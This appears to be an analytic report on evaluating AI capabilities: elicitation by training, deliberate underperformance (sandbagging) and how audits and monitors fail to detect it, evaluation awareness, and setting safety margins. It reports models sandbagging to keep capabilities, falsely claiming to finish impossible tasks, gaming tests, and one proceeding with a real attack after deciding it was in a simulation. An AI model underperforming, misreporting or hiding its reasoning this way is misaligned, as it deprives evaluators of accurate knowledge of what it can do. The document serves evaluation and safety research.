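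Memorized problems may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the evidence of leaked problems concerns only test sets such as MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* reports that other work found such gains in models outside the Qwen family, and that clipping may be too weak to account for them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the effect depends on both the starting model and the prompt. The researchers trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens with random rewards, and adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem sharply changed the outcome. They suggest that the instruction can prompt useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

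Evaluators who use reinforcement learning can add a second training run with random rewards as a control. If random rewards produce nearly the same gain as correct ones on problems written after the model's training data ended, the model probably already had the ability. On an older benchmark, the same result may only mean that the model remembers the answers. Random rewards aren't a reliable substitute for correct ones, because their effect varies so much between model families.

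### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts, as measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made solutions the original models could already produce more likely, but did not add new ones.

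A made-up example shows how both results can be true. The original model has a 5% chance per attempt on 80 of 100 tasks and no chance on the other 20. Training raises its chance to 70% on 60 of those 80 tasks but reduces it to zero on the rest.

| | Score with 1 attempt | Score with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4% | about 80% |
| After training | 42% | 60% |

An evaluator who tested only the trained model would miss 20 tasks that an attacker could complete with the original by trying many times. When both versions are available, it makes sense to give the original many attempts too, at least on tasks where an attacker could recognise a correct answer.

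Researchers still dispute the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards did better on the new calculations than the best of 16 attempts by the original model, but Llama 3.1 8B did not. The Qwen result contradicts the claim at 16 attempts, but it doesn't show what would happen with hundreds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original limits.

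Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, can add new ways of reasoning. Demonstrations from a stronger model may therefore raise an evaluation score by teaching the model new skills. An attacker with access to the stronger model could train the model the same way, so the higher score may still belong in C(B).

### OpenAI's worst-case study

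OpenAI used training to estimate what attackers could do with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it planned to publish. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is unusually explicit about the budget B, assuming an attacker who has technical expertise, suitable data and millions of dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

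Wallace and colleagues trained one version of the model to stop refusing, then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They compared these with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. They also compared the biology version with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Some of the biology tests also had scores from human experts.

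The biology tests covered planning, practical laboratory knowledge and finding mistakes in experimental procedures. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still scored below experts at finding mistakes in procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one benchmark and trailed it on the others. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

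Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, where the model had never refused and seldom found anything useful online. Training improved scores on professional-level hacking exercises only slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Other methods, including demonstrations from a stronger model, added at most four percentage points.

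Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. They consider this feasible for a well-funded attacker searching public code for weaknesses, but think it would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then released the weights.

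The study is far more informative than a test of the public version would have been, because refusals would have hidden much of that version's ability in biology. But it gives only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their harnesses were simple. They also say that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data.

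Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them the same tools, so the comparison probably understates what those models can do. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous compared with them than it is, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that the release added little to existing risk. But a small increase doesn't mean the overall risk is low. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

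Scoring below o3 is also less reassuring if o3 was more dangerous than OpenAI believed. OpenAI had an interest in releasing the model, although SecureBio's participation gives some outside support for the biology results.

### When training misses the ability

Redwood Research expects training to fail for fairly ordinary reasons. Human demonstrations may teach the model a weaker approach than its own. For example, a model might recognise the owner of an anonymous account from their writing style. A person preparing demonstrations in a hurry would probably miss this clue, so the training data would contain no examples of using it. Training on human scores has a similar weakness if the scorers can't recognise exceptionally good work.

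Spending more time can make up for some of this. Redwood Research points out that a person could spend a week preparing or judging an action that a model produces in five minutes. But at that pace, testers may be able to collect only a handful of examples. A handful was enough for some password-locked models, but may not be for an ability that is harder to elicit.

Testers can also have too little data to train the model on every dangerous task. Suppose they have ten tasks and randomly split them into five for training and five for testing. One of the test tasks is secretly coordinating with another AI system. If something holds the model back only on that task, training on the five training tasks may not remove it, and the low score will look like inability.

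Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can reinforce only what the model tries. The 50 rounds of expert iteration in Greenblatt and colleagues' study produced 32,000 attempts. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt would succeed about 32 times, even if training didn't improve its chances. If the chance were one in a million, the model would have a 97% chance of never succeeding. With a pass-or-fail score, the attempts selected as best would then be a random sample of failures, and training would have nothing useful to reinforce.

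Testers can look for this problem by counting successes early in training. If there are none, they can begin with easier tasks, give partial credit or add a few demonstrations. Redwood Research also suggests that people propose specific strategies and check that the model really tries them, which would help even if the model were deliberately avoiding good ones. This approach is harder when there are many possible strategies and people can't guess which ones suit the model.

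Some abilities may not come from direct training. Redwood Research imagines a model that learns from experience over a month of work, even though its developer trained it only on tasks lasting a few days. The developer might have no effective way to train the model over a whole month, and so couldn't use training to find out how well it can learn over that time.

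## Checking whether the model is underperforming on purpose

Testers who cannot fine-tune a model, or who lack good answers to train it on, have to judge from its behavior whether it did its best. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators narrows the definition to cases where the model holds back because a strong result would conflict with some objective.

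### Telling sandbagging from other failures

Suppose a model could solve 60% of a set of hacking exercises but solves only 30%. It may be sandbagging, which means failing on purpose because of what the testers might do with a high score, but refusals, low effort or ordinary mistakes could also explain the gap. If the model refused exercises it could have solved, the logs will usually contain an objection or an evasion. If it made little effort, it probably gives up early on harmless tasks too. If it made ordinary mistakes, they should become more common as the exercises get harder.

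Testers can look for this by asking the same questions twice and changing only the consequences of doing well. If S₀ is the score when nothing depends on the result and S₁ is the score when the model has a reason to fail, then

$$\text{sandbagging effect} = S_0 - S_1$$

Evaluators can check for deliberate underperformance by giving a model the same task under two conditions, with different stated consequences for a high score, and comparing the results. A lack of skill lowers both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. The comparison works only if the model believes the stated consequences. It also fails to detect a model that infers, in both conditions, that a high score on a dangerous task could lead to restrictions.

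Some cases are hard to classify because the model underperforms without planning to mislead the testers. Redwood Research notes that even a helpful-only model may be averse to dangerous tasks and do them badly. A model may also imitate what a person would write in reply to an odd instruction, such as one to fool a detector, instead of working out how to follow it.

Notes by hugobowne on Anthropic's April 2026 system card describe another borderline case, in which a model wavered between two results and submitted the one that looked less suspicious. It said it did this to avoid seeming to cheat, so it was managing the testers' impression of it but not hiding an ability.

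A model may also underperform because somebody told it to, as a dishonest developer might to get a reassuring result. Testers who write their own prompts can rule out an instruction in the prompt, but not one that the developer trained into the model. If the model chooses to underperform, there may be no instruction to find. So when a model does badly in an experiment because it was told to, this shows that it can underperform on purpose, but not that it would do so without being told.

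*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that a developer could cause underperformance by accident. For example, training that removes only open refusals might leave a model that no longer objects but still does the task badly.

### Why awareness of a test proves little

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being tested. Reviewers usually look for it in the model's written reasoning. It does not by itself show that the model is sandbagging, since either can occur without the other.

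A model that believes it is in a test may still try its hardest. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if its environment were real. According to a letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, the model then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The environment was real, and the model went ahead. Believing it was in a test made the model less cautious without making it less capable.

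A model can underperform without recognising that it is being tested. An aversion to certain subjects, or a habit left over from training, would lower its performance on those subjects whether or not it was in a test. A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of its 2026 audits from records in which the model never mentioned being in an evaluation, but warned that the lack of any mention was far from conclusive.

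A model can also recognise a test but misunderstand its purpose. The trade publication Forkast describes a model that tried to game a sandbagging test run by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In about 70% of the samples, the model was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring.

### Apollo's test of GPT-5.5

Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-5.5 before its release. In the sandbagging tests, the model learned that high scores might lead its developer to block its deployment or remove the ability being tested. Apollo compared the model's answers with those it gave without this incentive.

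According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly on two versions of a question-and-answer test, with and without an incentive to underperform. On a third test, which gave it a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had evaluated that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

Apollo also read the model's reasoning. On the third test, 52% of the samples with the incentive showed moderate or stronger signs that the model thought it was being evaluated for alignment (whether its goals and conduct match what its developer intends). The figure was 0% in the samples without the incentive. In some of its reasoning, the model called the task a "sandbagging/deception eval".

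The correct answers are good evidence that the model did not underperform on these questions when it had this incentive, but weaker evidence that it would not do so on a real test of dangerous abilities. A model that recognises a sandbagging test has an obvious reason to answer correctly, even if it would sandbag elsewhere.

The 52% and 0% figures are mainly evidence about the test. Adding the incentive made the model much more likely to mention an evaluation, so the scenario was not very convincing. But these signs of awareness did not come with lower scores, and they don't show that the model was hiding anything.

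Recognising the test also can't explain all the correct answers, at least if the model recognised it only when its reasoning mentioned a test. The model got 0.4% of the answers wrong on the third test. Even if all those errors fell among the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, its accuracy on those samples would still be about 99.2%. But the model may have recognised the test in some of them without writing it down.

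GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. These claims exaggerate what the model can do, so they don't suggest sandbagging, but they make it harder to conclude from the sandbagging tests that the model is generally trustworthy.

### Three reasons to think a model isn't sandbagging

In the Redwood Research post on elicitation, Joshua Clymer proposed three kinds of evidence developers could use to argue that sandbagging is unlikely. Models were weaker when he wrote, and he thought they could not yet sandbag in a targeted way.

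One argument that a model isn't underperforming on purpose is that it cannot devise the strategy. Clymer compares a capability evaluation to a prison warden asking a prisoner to try to escape, to see how clever the prisoner is. Most people would see at once why they shouldn't try very hard. Clymer thought that language models were at most just beginning to be able to reason this way, though he noted that nobody had tested this rigorously.

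This argument no longer works for leading models. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged in some tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The result shows that GPT-5 could come up with this strategy, but not how often it would sandbag in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the tests to create a conflict between scoring well and keeping those capabilities, and the goals in the model's instructions strongly influenced its behavior. GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag in Apollo's tests, but it could evidently name the strategy.

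A developer can still argue that a model would sandbag clumsily. The model that misread Apollo's test in 70% of samples gives this argument some support. However, a model doesn't have to understand every test to lower its score on one that matters.

**Scores follow earlier trends.** A new model that scores well below the trend set by its predecessors may be holding back. Clymer thought models would struggle to keep their scores on a smooth curve, especially the first time they sandbagged, but he acknowledged that many abilities improve unpredictably even when models do their best.

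In 2026, measurements are often too imprecise for this check. METR's standard estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon had a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours, so a model could conceal half its ability and still appear to be on trend. Scores also fall for no obvious reason. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists results from a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, while the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The drop could be due to chance, different training or sandbagging, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

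A smooth trend doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance either, because the trend would also be smooth if several models in a row held back by about the same proportion. Checking the trend therefore works best for catching a sudden, large drop in an ability that is measured precisely.

**Performance across tasks follows the usual pattern.** Models usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones, so a model that solves hard problems but fails easy ones should be investigated further. Clymer cites research by van der Weij and colleagues suggesting that such patterns could make sandbagging very easy to detect.

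Clymer also describes a dilemma for a sandbagging model. If it holds back on only a few tasks, those results will stand out, but holding back on many makes ordinary training more likely to remove the habit, because the developer is constantly trying to improve the model's general performance. The dilemma is weaker for unfamiliar abilities, where nobody knows what score to expect. His example is a model manipulating its own internal activity to fool a detector.

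Current models score unevenly across tests and settings even when nobody suspects sandbagging. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. Anthropic's internal "Model 2" scored 62.8% on the researcher test, 12.5 points above Mythos 5, but led it by only 1.5 points on a broader capability index. Thezvi equates that 1.5-point lead to about a month of normal progress and suspects that Anthropic hadn't given the model many general skills. Wrong answer keys can also make a stronger model fail where a weaker one passes. Uneven scores are therefore a good reason to read the logs, but they aren't enough to conclude that a model is sandbagging.

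The trend and the profile can still support a broader argument, but neither is strong enough to be its main evidence. They are most useful for common skills, such as programming, for which testers have many earlier results, and least useful for new and dangerous abilities, which developers most need to rule out.

### AISI's audit exercise

In December 2025, AISI published an exercise that tested how well investigators could identify sandbagging. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed in certain conditions, and a second team had to identify which ones. The investigators spent 160 person-hours on the models without being allowed to train them, and another 80 with training allowed.

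Taylor and colleagues report that the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly accused all three honest ones. With training they classified two correctly. Guessing by coin toss would have averaged 2.5 correct, and calling every model honest would have got three right.

The exercise and later analysis covered ten detection methods, which the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* sorts into three groups:

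- Methods that use only the model's outputs had very little success. Reading the logs and asking the model in different ways did not reliably separate sandbagging models from honest ones.
- Methods that examine the model's internal activity were more promising. Simple classifiers called linear probes found signs of deception in one sandbagging model, but they also raised false alarms.
- Training on the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, with a single correct example. Training on a different task was less reliable.

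Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because training on the same example sometimes improved honest models too. A jump in the score after training therefore doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging. Testers who only want to know what the model can do can often report the higher score without finding out why it rose, but AISI argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

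The exercise can't provide a general detection rate because it involved one team of investigators and ten models, including those from a practice round, and both sandbagging models in the final round came from the same version of Llama. People had trained the models directly to underperform. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might be easier to catch because it may have to reason about when to sandbag, or harder to catch if it adapts to the investigation. Training on demonstrations may also work less well on such a model. This training is impractical for many open-ended tasks, where testers can't easily demonstrate a perfect answer, and outside evaluators often lack the access it requires.

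### Anthropic's 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report treats sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as a real possibility. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks models could do worse on tests of dangerous abilities either because people instruct them to or because they choose to. A model might underperform to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic also accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

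Even so, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the overall misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", and attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. According to thezvi's summary of the supporting tests, the models were bad at reasoning without showing it, at keeping things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that if the claim is false, many of its other conclusions fail too.

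The reasoning is partly circular, because a model with strong covert abilities might do badly on purpose in the tests designed to find them. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, already included a section on whether sandbagging could distort the company's picture of its models' limits.

Anthropic also expects to catch deliberate sandbagging over time. thezvi agrees, but doubts it would catch a model that merely lacks motivation, which he thinks already happens to some extent. He also questions how much Anthropic would notice. In 141,006 evaluation runs, its models had unintended access to the internet, and three incidents involved attacks on real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its old records after a similar failure at OpenAI. Sandbagging may be harder to detect than those attacks, which were carried out openly and left records, because its only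 trace may be a lower score.

Anthropic plans to make its tests more realistic and to keep developing evidence that doesn't depend on them, such as monitoring models in use. This is sensible because a model's success in ordinary work would show that a low test score was misleading. However, monitoring can't reveal an ability that ordinary tasks don't require.

### When testers find no sign of sandbagging

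How much a clean result should reassure testers depends on how often their checks would catch a sandbagging model. Suppose testers start with a 5% estimate that a model is sandbagging, and their checks flag 60% of sandbagging models and 30% of honest ones. The estimate should then fall only to about 3% if the checks don't flag the model, and rise only to about 10% if they do. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for leading models.

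Finding no sandbagging is also weaker evidence if the model can control what reviewers see. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no instances of sandbagging by Claude Mythos 5.1. It also reported that the model was among the most capable it had tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks. These abilities make the model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence about sandbagging, though they don't imply that it used them to sandbag.

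A comparison with earlier models supports an even narrower conclusion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models Apollo compared it with. If those models had undetected problems, GPT-5.6 Sol could share them.

Evaluators can reasonably say that they found no evidence of sandbagging with the methods, tasks and incentives they used. They can make a stronger claim if changing the incentives did not change the score, they had access to the model's reasoning and internal activity, and training the model on correct examples of the task did not produce a significant gain. Even then, they have only shown that sandbagging is a less likely explanation for the low score, and the model may still have the ability.

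## Turning a measured score into an upper bound

Even when testers find no sign of sandbagging, their best measured score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs an upper bound, meaning a level of capability that the model is unlikely to exceed in the hands of the people who might misuse it. To get from one to the other, the developer has to allow for three separate uncertainties:

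- **Sampling error.** The model might have scored differently on another run, or on other tasks of the same kind.
- **Untested elicitation.** A protocol that nobody tried might have produced a better score within the attackers' budget.
- **The step from test tasks to real harm.** A model might be dangerous at a score that the developer considers safe, for instance because the test tasks are harder than the real ones.

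Standard statistics covers only sampling error.

### What a confidence interval covers

Suppose a model fails all 60 of its attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

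This limit applies only to the protocol the testers used. With a better harness, the same model might succeed half the time, and the 60 failures would be no evidence against that.

Even for the protocol tested, an upper bound of 4.9% may be too high to be reassuring. A model with a 4.8% success rate could still fail 60 times in a row, but an attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper bound to 0.1%, testers would need to see about 3,000 failures in a row.

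The attempts also have to be independent. If the testers instead made five attempts at each of 12 tasks, and the model always gave the same result on a given task, they would have only 12 independent observations. Twelve failures give an upper limit of about 22% for the share of such tasks that the model can do.

In its 2024 example protocol for testing dangerous autonomous abilities, METR suggests that testers who need to show a model is below a threshold should repeat all the tasks until the 95% confidence interval lies below it, or else treat the model as above it. METR adds that they must correct for stopping early. If a model is exactly at the threshold, a single 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of falling entirely below it. That chance rises to about 7% if testers check after each of five equal batches of data and stop as soon as the interval falls below the threshold.

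METR doesn't think a stricter confidence interval would help much, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the threshold is in the right place. It would rather testers work on that question than on moving from 95% to 99% confidence.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can solve 50% of hacking tasks of a certain type. In the test, the model solves 12 of 60 tasks, or 20%, and the 95% interval extends up to about 32%. The success rate is still rising at the token cap, by 8 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The developer thinks a serious attacker could use ten times the tested token budget and might build a better harness.

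| Step | Points added | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | | 20% | 12 of 60 tasks |
| Sampling error | 12 | 32% | Statistical calculation |
| Ten times the token budget | 8 | 40% | Measured slope, assumed to continue |
| Better harness | 8 | 48% | Judgement |

The total is 2 points below the threshold, so the developer could claim that ordinary safeguards are enough. But only the sampling error comes from a standard calculation, and the result depends on several judgement calls.

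The 8-point harness allowance is the gain METR got for GPT-4 from better harnesses in 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 gained nothing measurable on METR's tasks when METR replaced ReAct with Claude Code, and an allowance of zero would leave the total at 40%. The same model gained 36 points on CORE-Bench from a change of harness, and an allowance that large would raise the total to 76%. The evaluated model stays below the threshold only if a better harness would add less than 10 points, and the developer has no data on that model to show that it would.

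If the attacker had 100 times the tested budget and the curve kept rising at the same rate, the total would be 56%.

If the model solved seven tasks with a tenth of the budget and 12 with all of it, the 8-point gain comes from only five tasks, and its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 18 points. Even a precise estimate of the gain wouldn't show what happens beyond the budget cap, where the score might level off or the model might start to solve a new group of longer tasks.

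Adding the gains from a larger budget and a better harness may overstate their combined effect, because both may help with the same tasks. The sum may also be too low, since a harness that preserves the model's memory can make extra tokens more useful. Nor is the total a 95% upper bound, because the developer has added a pessimistic figure for sampling error to its best guesses for everything else.

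**The danger threshold.** Somebody had to decide that 50% was the right place for it.

The developer can replace some of these guesses with measurements by running the model with the larger budget and trying a second harness, at least on some of the tasks. Testing on 240 tasks instead of 60 would reduce the allowance for sampling error from 12 points to less than 6, if the score stayed at 20%. But it wouldn't reduce the allowance for a better harness.

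### Choosing the threshold

According to METR, a developer choosing a threshold has to say what probability of catastrophe it will accept, estimate how likely an AI agent with a given score is to cause one, and adjust the measured score for improvements that might follow the test. METR's example of an acceptable probability is a total risk below 1% over a company's whole existence, which might require keeping the risk from the next few increases in model size below 0.1%. It notes that most industries would not tolerate a risk this high.

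The second part is the hardest to estimate. METR gives the example of working out what abilities an AI system would need to acquire, pay for and maintain its own computer chips. A developer can sometimes avoid part of the problem by testing an easier ability that the dangerous one requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, used a checkpoint: the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks. If a model couldn't do these, Anthropic would consider that sufficient evidence that the model couldn't automate the work of an AI researcher.

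This approach leaves more room for error, because the model would have to improve a lot to get from the easier ability to the dangerous one. It fails if there is a way to cause harm without the easier ability. METR acknowledges that its tasks would not detect a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but poor at using a computer.

Combining many results into one score can also hide a dangerous ability. METR's protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes at level 0 to between 64 and 256 hours at level 6. It averages the success rates within each level and adds the seven averages together to give L. The horizon in hours is then

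$$H = \frac{4^L}{60}$$

This calculation differs from the fitted curve METR uses for its current time horizons. In one of METR's invented examples, a model succeeds on 70% of level 1 tasks and a smaller share at each higher level, but still completes 20% of level 6 tasks. Its horizon is only 2.8 hours, although it sometimes completes work that would take a person a month. METR says testers should treat such an uneven profile as a warning and assume the combined score is misleading.

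METR averages a model's results across runs rather than checking whether it ever succeeds. METR's tasks are mostly routine steps, and an autonomous system would have to complete dozens of them in a row, so a model that succeeds at each one 10% of the time would almost never finish. That reasoning doesn't apply to a task where one success is enough to do serious harm. For such tasks, METR suggests giving the model perhaps ten times the budget and letting it divide that budget among attempts.

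### How METR and the companies have set margins

The allowances in the worked case make up a safety margin, which is the distance a developer keeps between the measured score and the danger threshold. In its protocol, METR calls for a margin that covers further increases in model size and some number of months of additional elicitation, but doesn't specify how large it should be. METR gives one figure, a horizon of one hour, which it calls very conservative. It thought that storing, using or releasing a model below that horizon, or training a version with up to four times the effective compute, was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe.

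A model that succeeded at nearly every task of up to an hour and no longer ones would be at about this limit. The limit was useful when leading models could not do that, but evaluators can't use it to clear a current one. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, far above one hour, though METR calculated it differently and doesn't consider it robust.

Anthropic (2023) did put a number on its margin, in the first version of its scaling policy. The policy measured progress in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic aimed to design its tests so that they would raise an alarm at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and to test again after every fourfold increase. If D is the dangerous amount, a model could be just below D/6 at one test and reach at most

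$$4 \times \frac{D}{6} = \frac{2}{3}D$$

before the next. Even in the worst case, the model would still need 1.5 times more effective compute to become dangerous.

The policy also set an elicitation budget by counting a model as dangerous if it could do the dangerous things immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of the cost of its training. But it acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do. A factor of 1.5 leaves little room for elicitation that the testers missed. Most of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey had a compute-equivalent gain above 5. Missing one technique of that size could use up the 1.5 and most of the original buffer, although those gains were measured on particular benchmarks and may not apply to the abilities Anthropic was testing.

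Anthropic dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1% figure in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to confidently predict the precise buffer needed. Instead, testers had to match the effort expected of attackers and estimate informally how much the results would improve with further research.

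Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required evidence that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic defined these as techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. The evidence had to leave a margin for improvements in the months after testing, in case someone stole the model or modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning products. Anthropic admitted that these later effects were very difficult to estimate.

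Version 3.0, in force from February 2026, has no numerical buffer either. It asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, and says that Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report with its evidence on its models' capabilities, its safeguards and its overall assessment of the risk. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the sections on Risk Reports and external review.

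The newer approach better reflects how little anyone knows about the right margin, and a Risk Report can use evidence that a fixed formula would leave out. But the sixfold buffer was a rule set in advance that outsiders could hold Anthropic to. When the company writes its argument after the results are in, it has more freedom to decide that its margin is large enough. METR wanted evaluations that developers could specify ahead of time and that depended as little as possible on the judgement of a small group, and version 3.0 moves away from that.

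OpenAI and Google DeepMind also attach safeguards to levels of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks areas such as biology and chemistry in which new capabilities could cause severe harm. The Decoder reports that the framework has two levels, High and Critical, and that OpenAI must secure a High system before deploying it. The framework lists sandbagging in a separate group of risks for which the evidence or the test methods are still inadequate. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties safeguards and deployment decisions to capabilities identified in evaluations. Both companies face the problem in the worked case whenever a model's score falls just short of a level.

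### Forecasting rare successes

Evaluators may test a model on a few thousand queries, while its users will send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduces a way to estimate from a small sample how a model will behave across far more queries.

Instead of recording whether each query produced a harmful answer, they measured the probability that it would, which they call the elicitation probability. If the harmful answer is a specific sentence, a program can calculate this from the model's token probabilities, even if the model never writes the sentence during the test. The forecast then takes four steps:

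1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the sample.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

If p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, the straight line is equivalent to

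$$-\log p(n) = A\,n^{-b}$$

where A and b come from the fit. The reason to expect a straight line is a result from the statistics of extreme values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a line.

Suppose that one query in 100 has a probability of at least one in a million of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.1%. If this pattern continues, each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves −log p, where p is the probability for the most effective query. Halving −log p means taking the square root of p, so the most effective query in 10,000 should produce a harmful answer about 3% of the time, and the most effective in 100,000 about 18% of the time. A test that took one answer from each of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful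 answers.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a helpful-only model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the results instead of just the highest. Forecasts that are too low matter most because they falsely reassure developers.

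The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, although most of the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors were tiny. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment in which they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the best query would work more than half the time.

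The forecasts depend on several assumptions:

- The queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. An attacker who learns from failures and changes approach breaks this assumption.
- The sample is large enough for its highest values to follow the pattern. The fit uses only ten of them, so a few unusual queries can change the forecast.
- The pattern continues beyond the range tested. Jones and colleagues checked it up to about three orders of magnitude, because generating billions of queries to check it further would have cost too much.

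The method therefore helps predict how often a model will succeed if many more people try the same kinds of thing, but it can't predict the effect of a harness that nobody has built. It would also be hard to apply to long agent tasks, because a model can succeed at them in so many ways that testers would have to estimate the probability of success from repeated attempts. At $10 per attempt, seeing one success with a probability of one in a million would cost about $10 million on average.

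Another approach is to search for the rare behavior directly, by optimizing the prompt or fine-tuning the model. Jones and colleagues point out that this may turn up a harmful answer that would never come up in practice, or miss one because testers search in the wrong place. Since the two approaches have different weaknesses, testers can learn more by using both.

### When a bound expires

An upper bound on what attackers can achieve holds only for the methods and prices it assumes. In the worked case, the bound was 2 points below the threshold. If the price of tokens then halved, an attacker with the same budget could buy twice as many. At 8 points per tenfold increase in tokens, this would add 2.4 points and put the total above the threshold, even though the model had not changed.

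METR considers a month of unsuccessful elicitation by a developer's team "moderately good evidence" that nobody else could make huge gains without a large effort. But it cautions that the team may have been unlucky and missed a simple trick, or that general progress in building AI agents may later make such gains easy.

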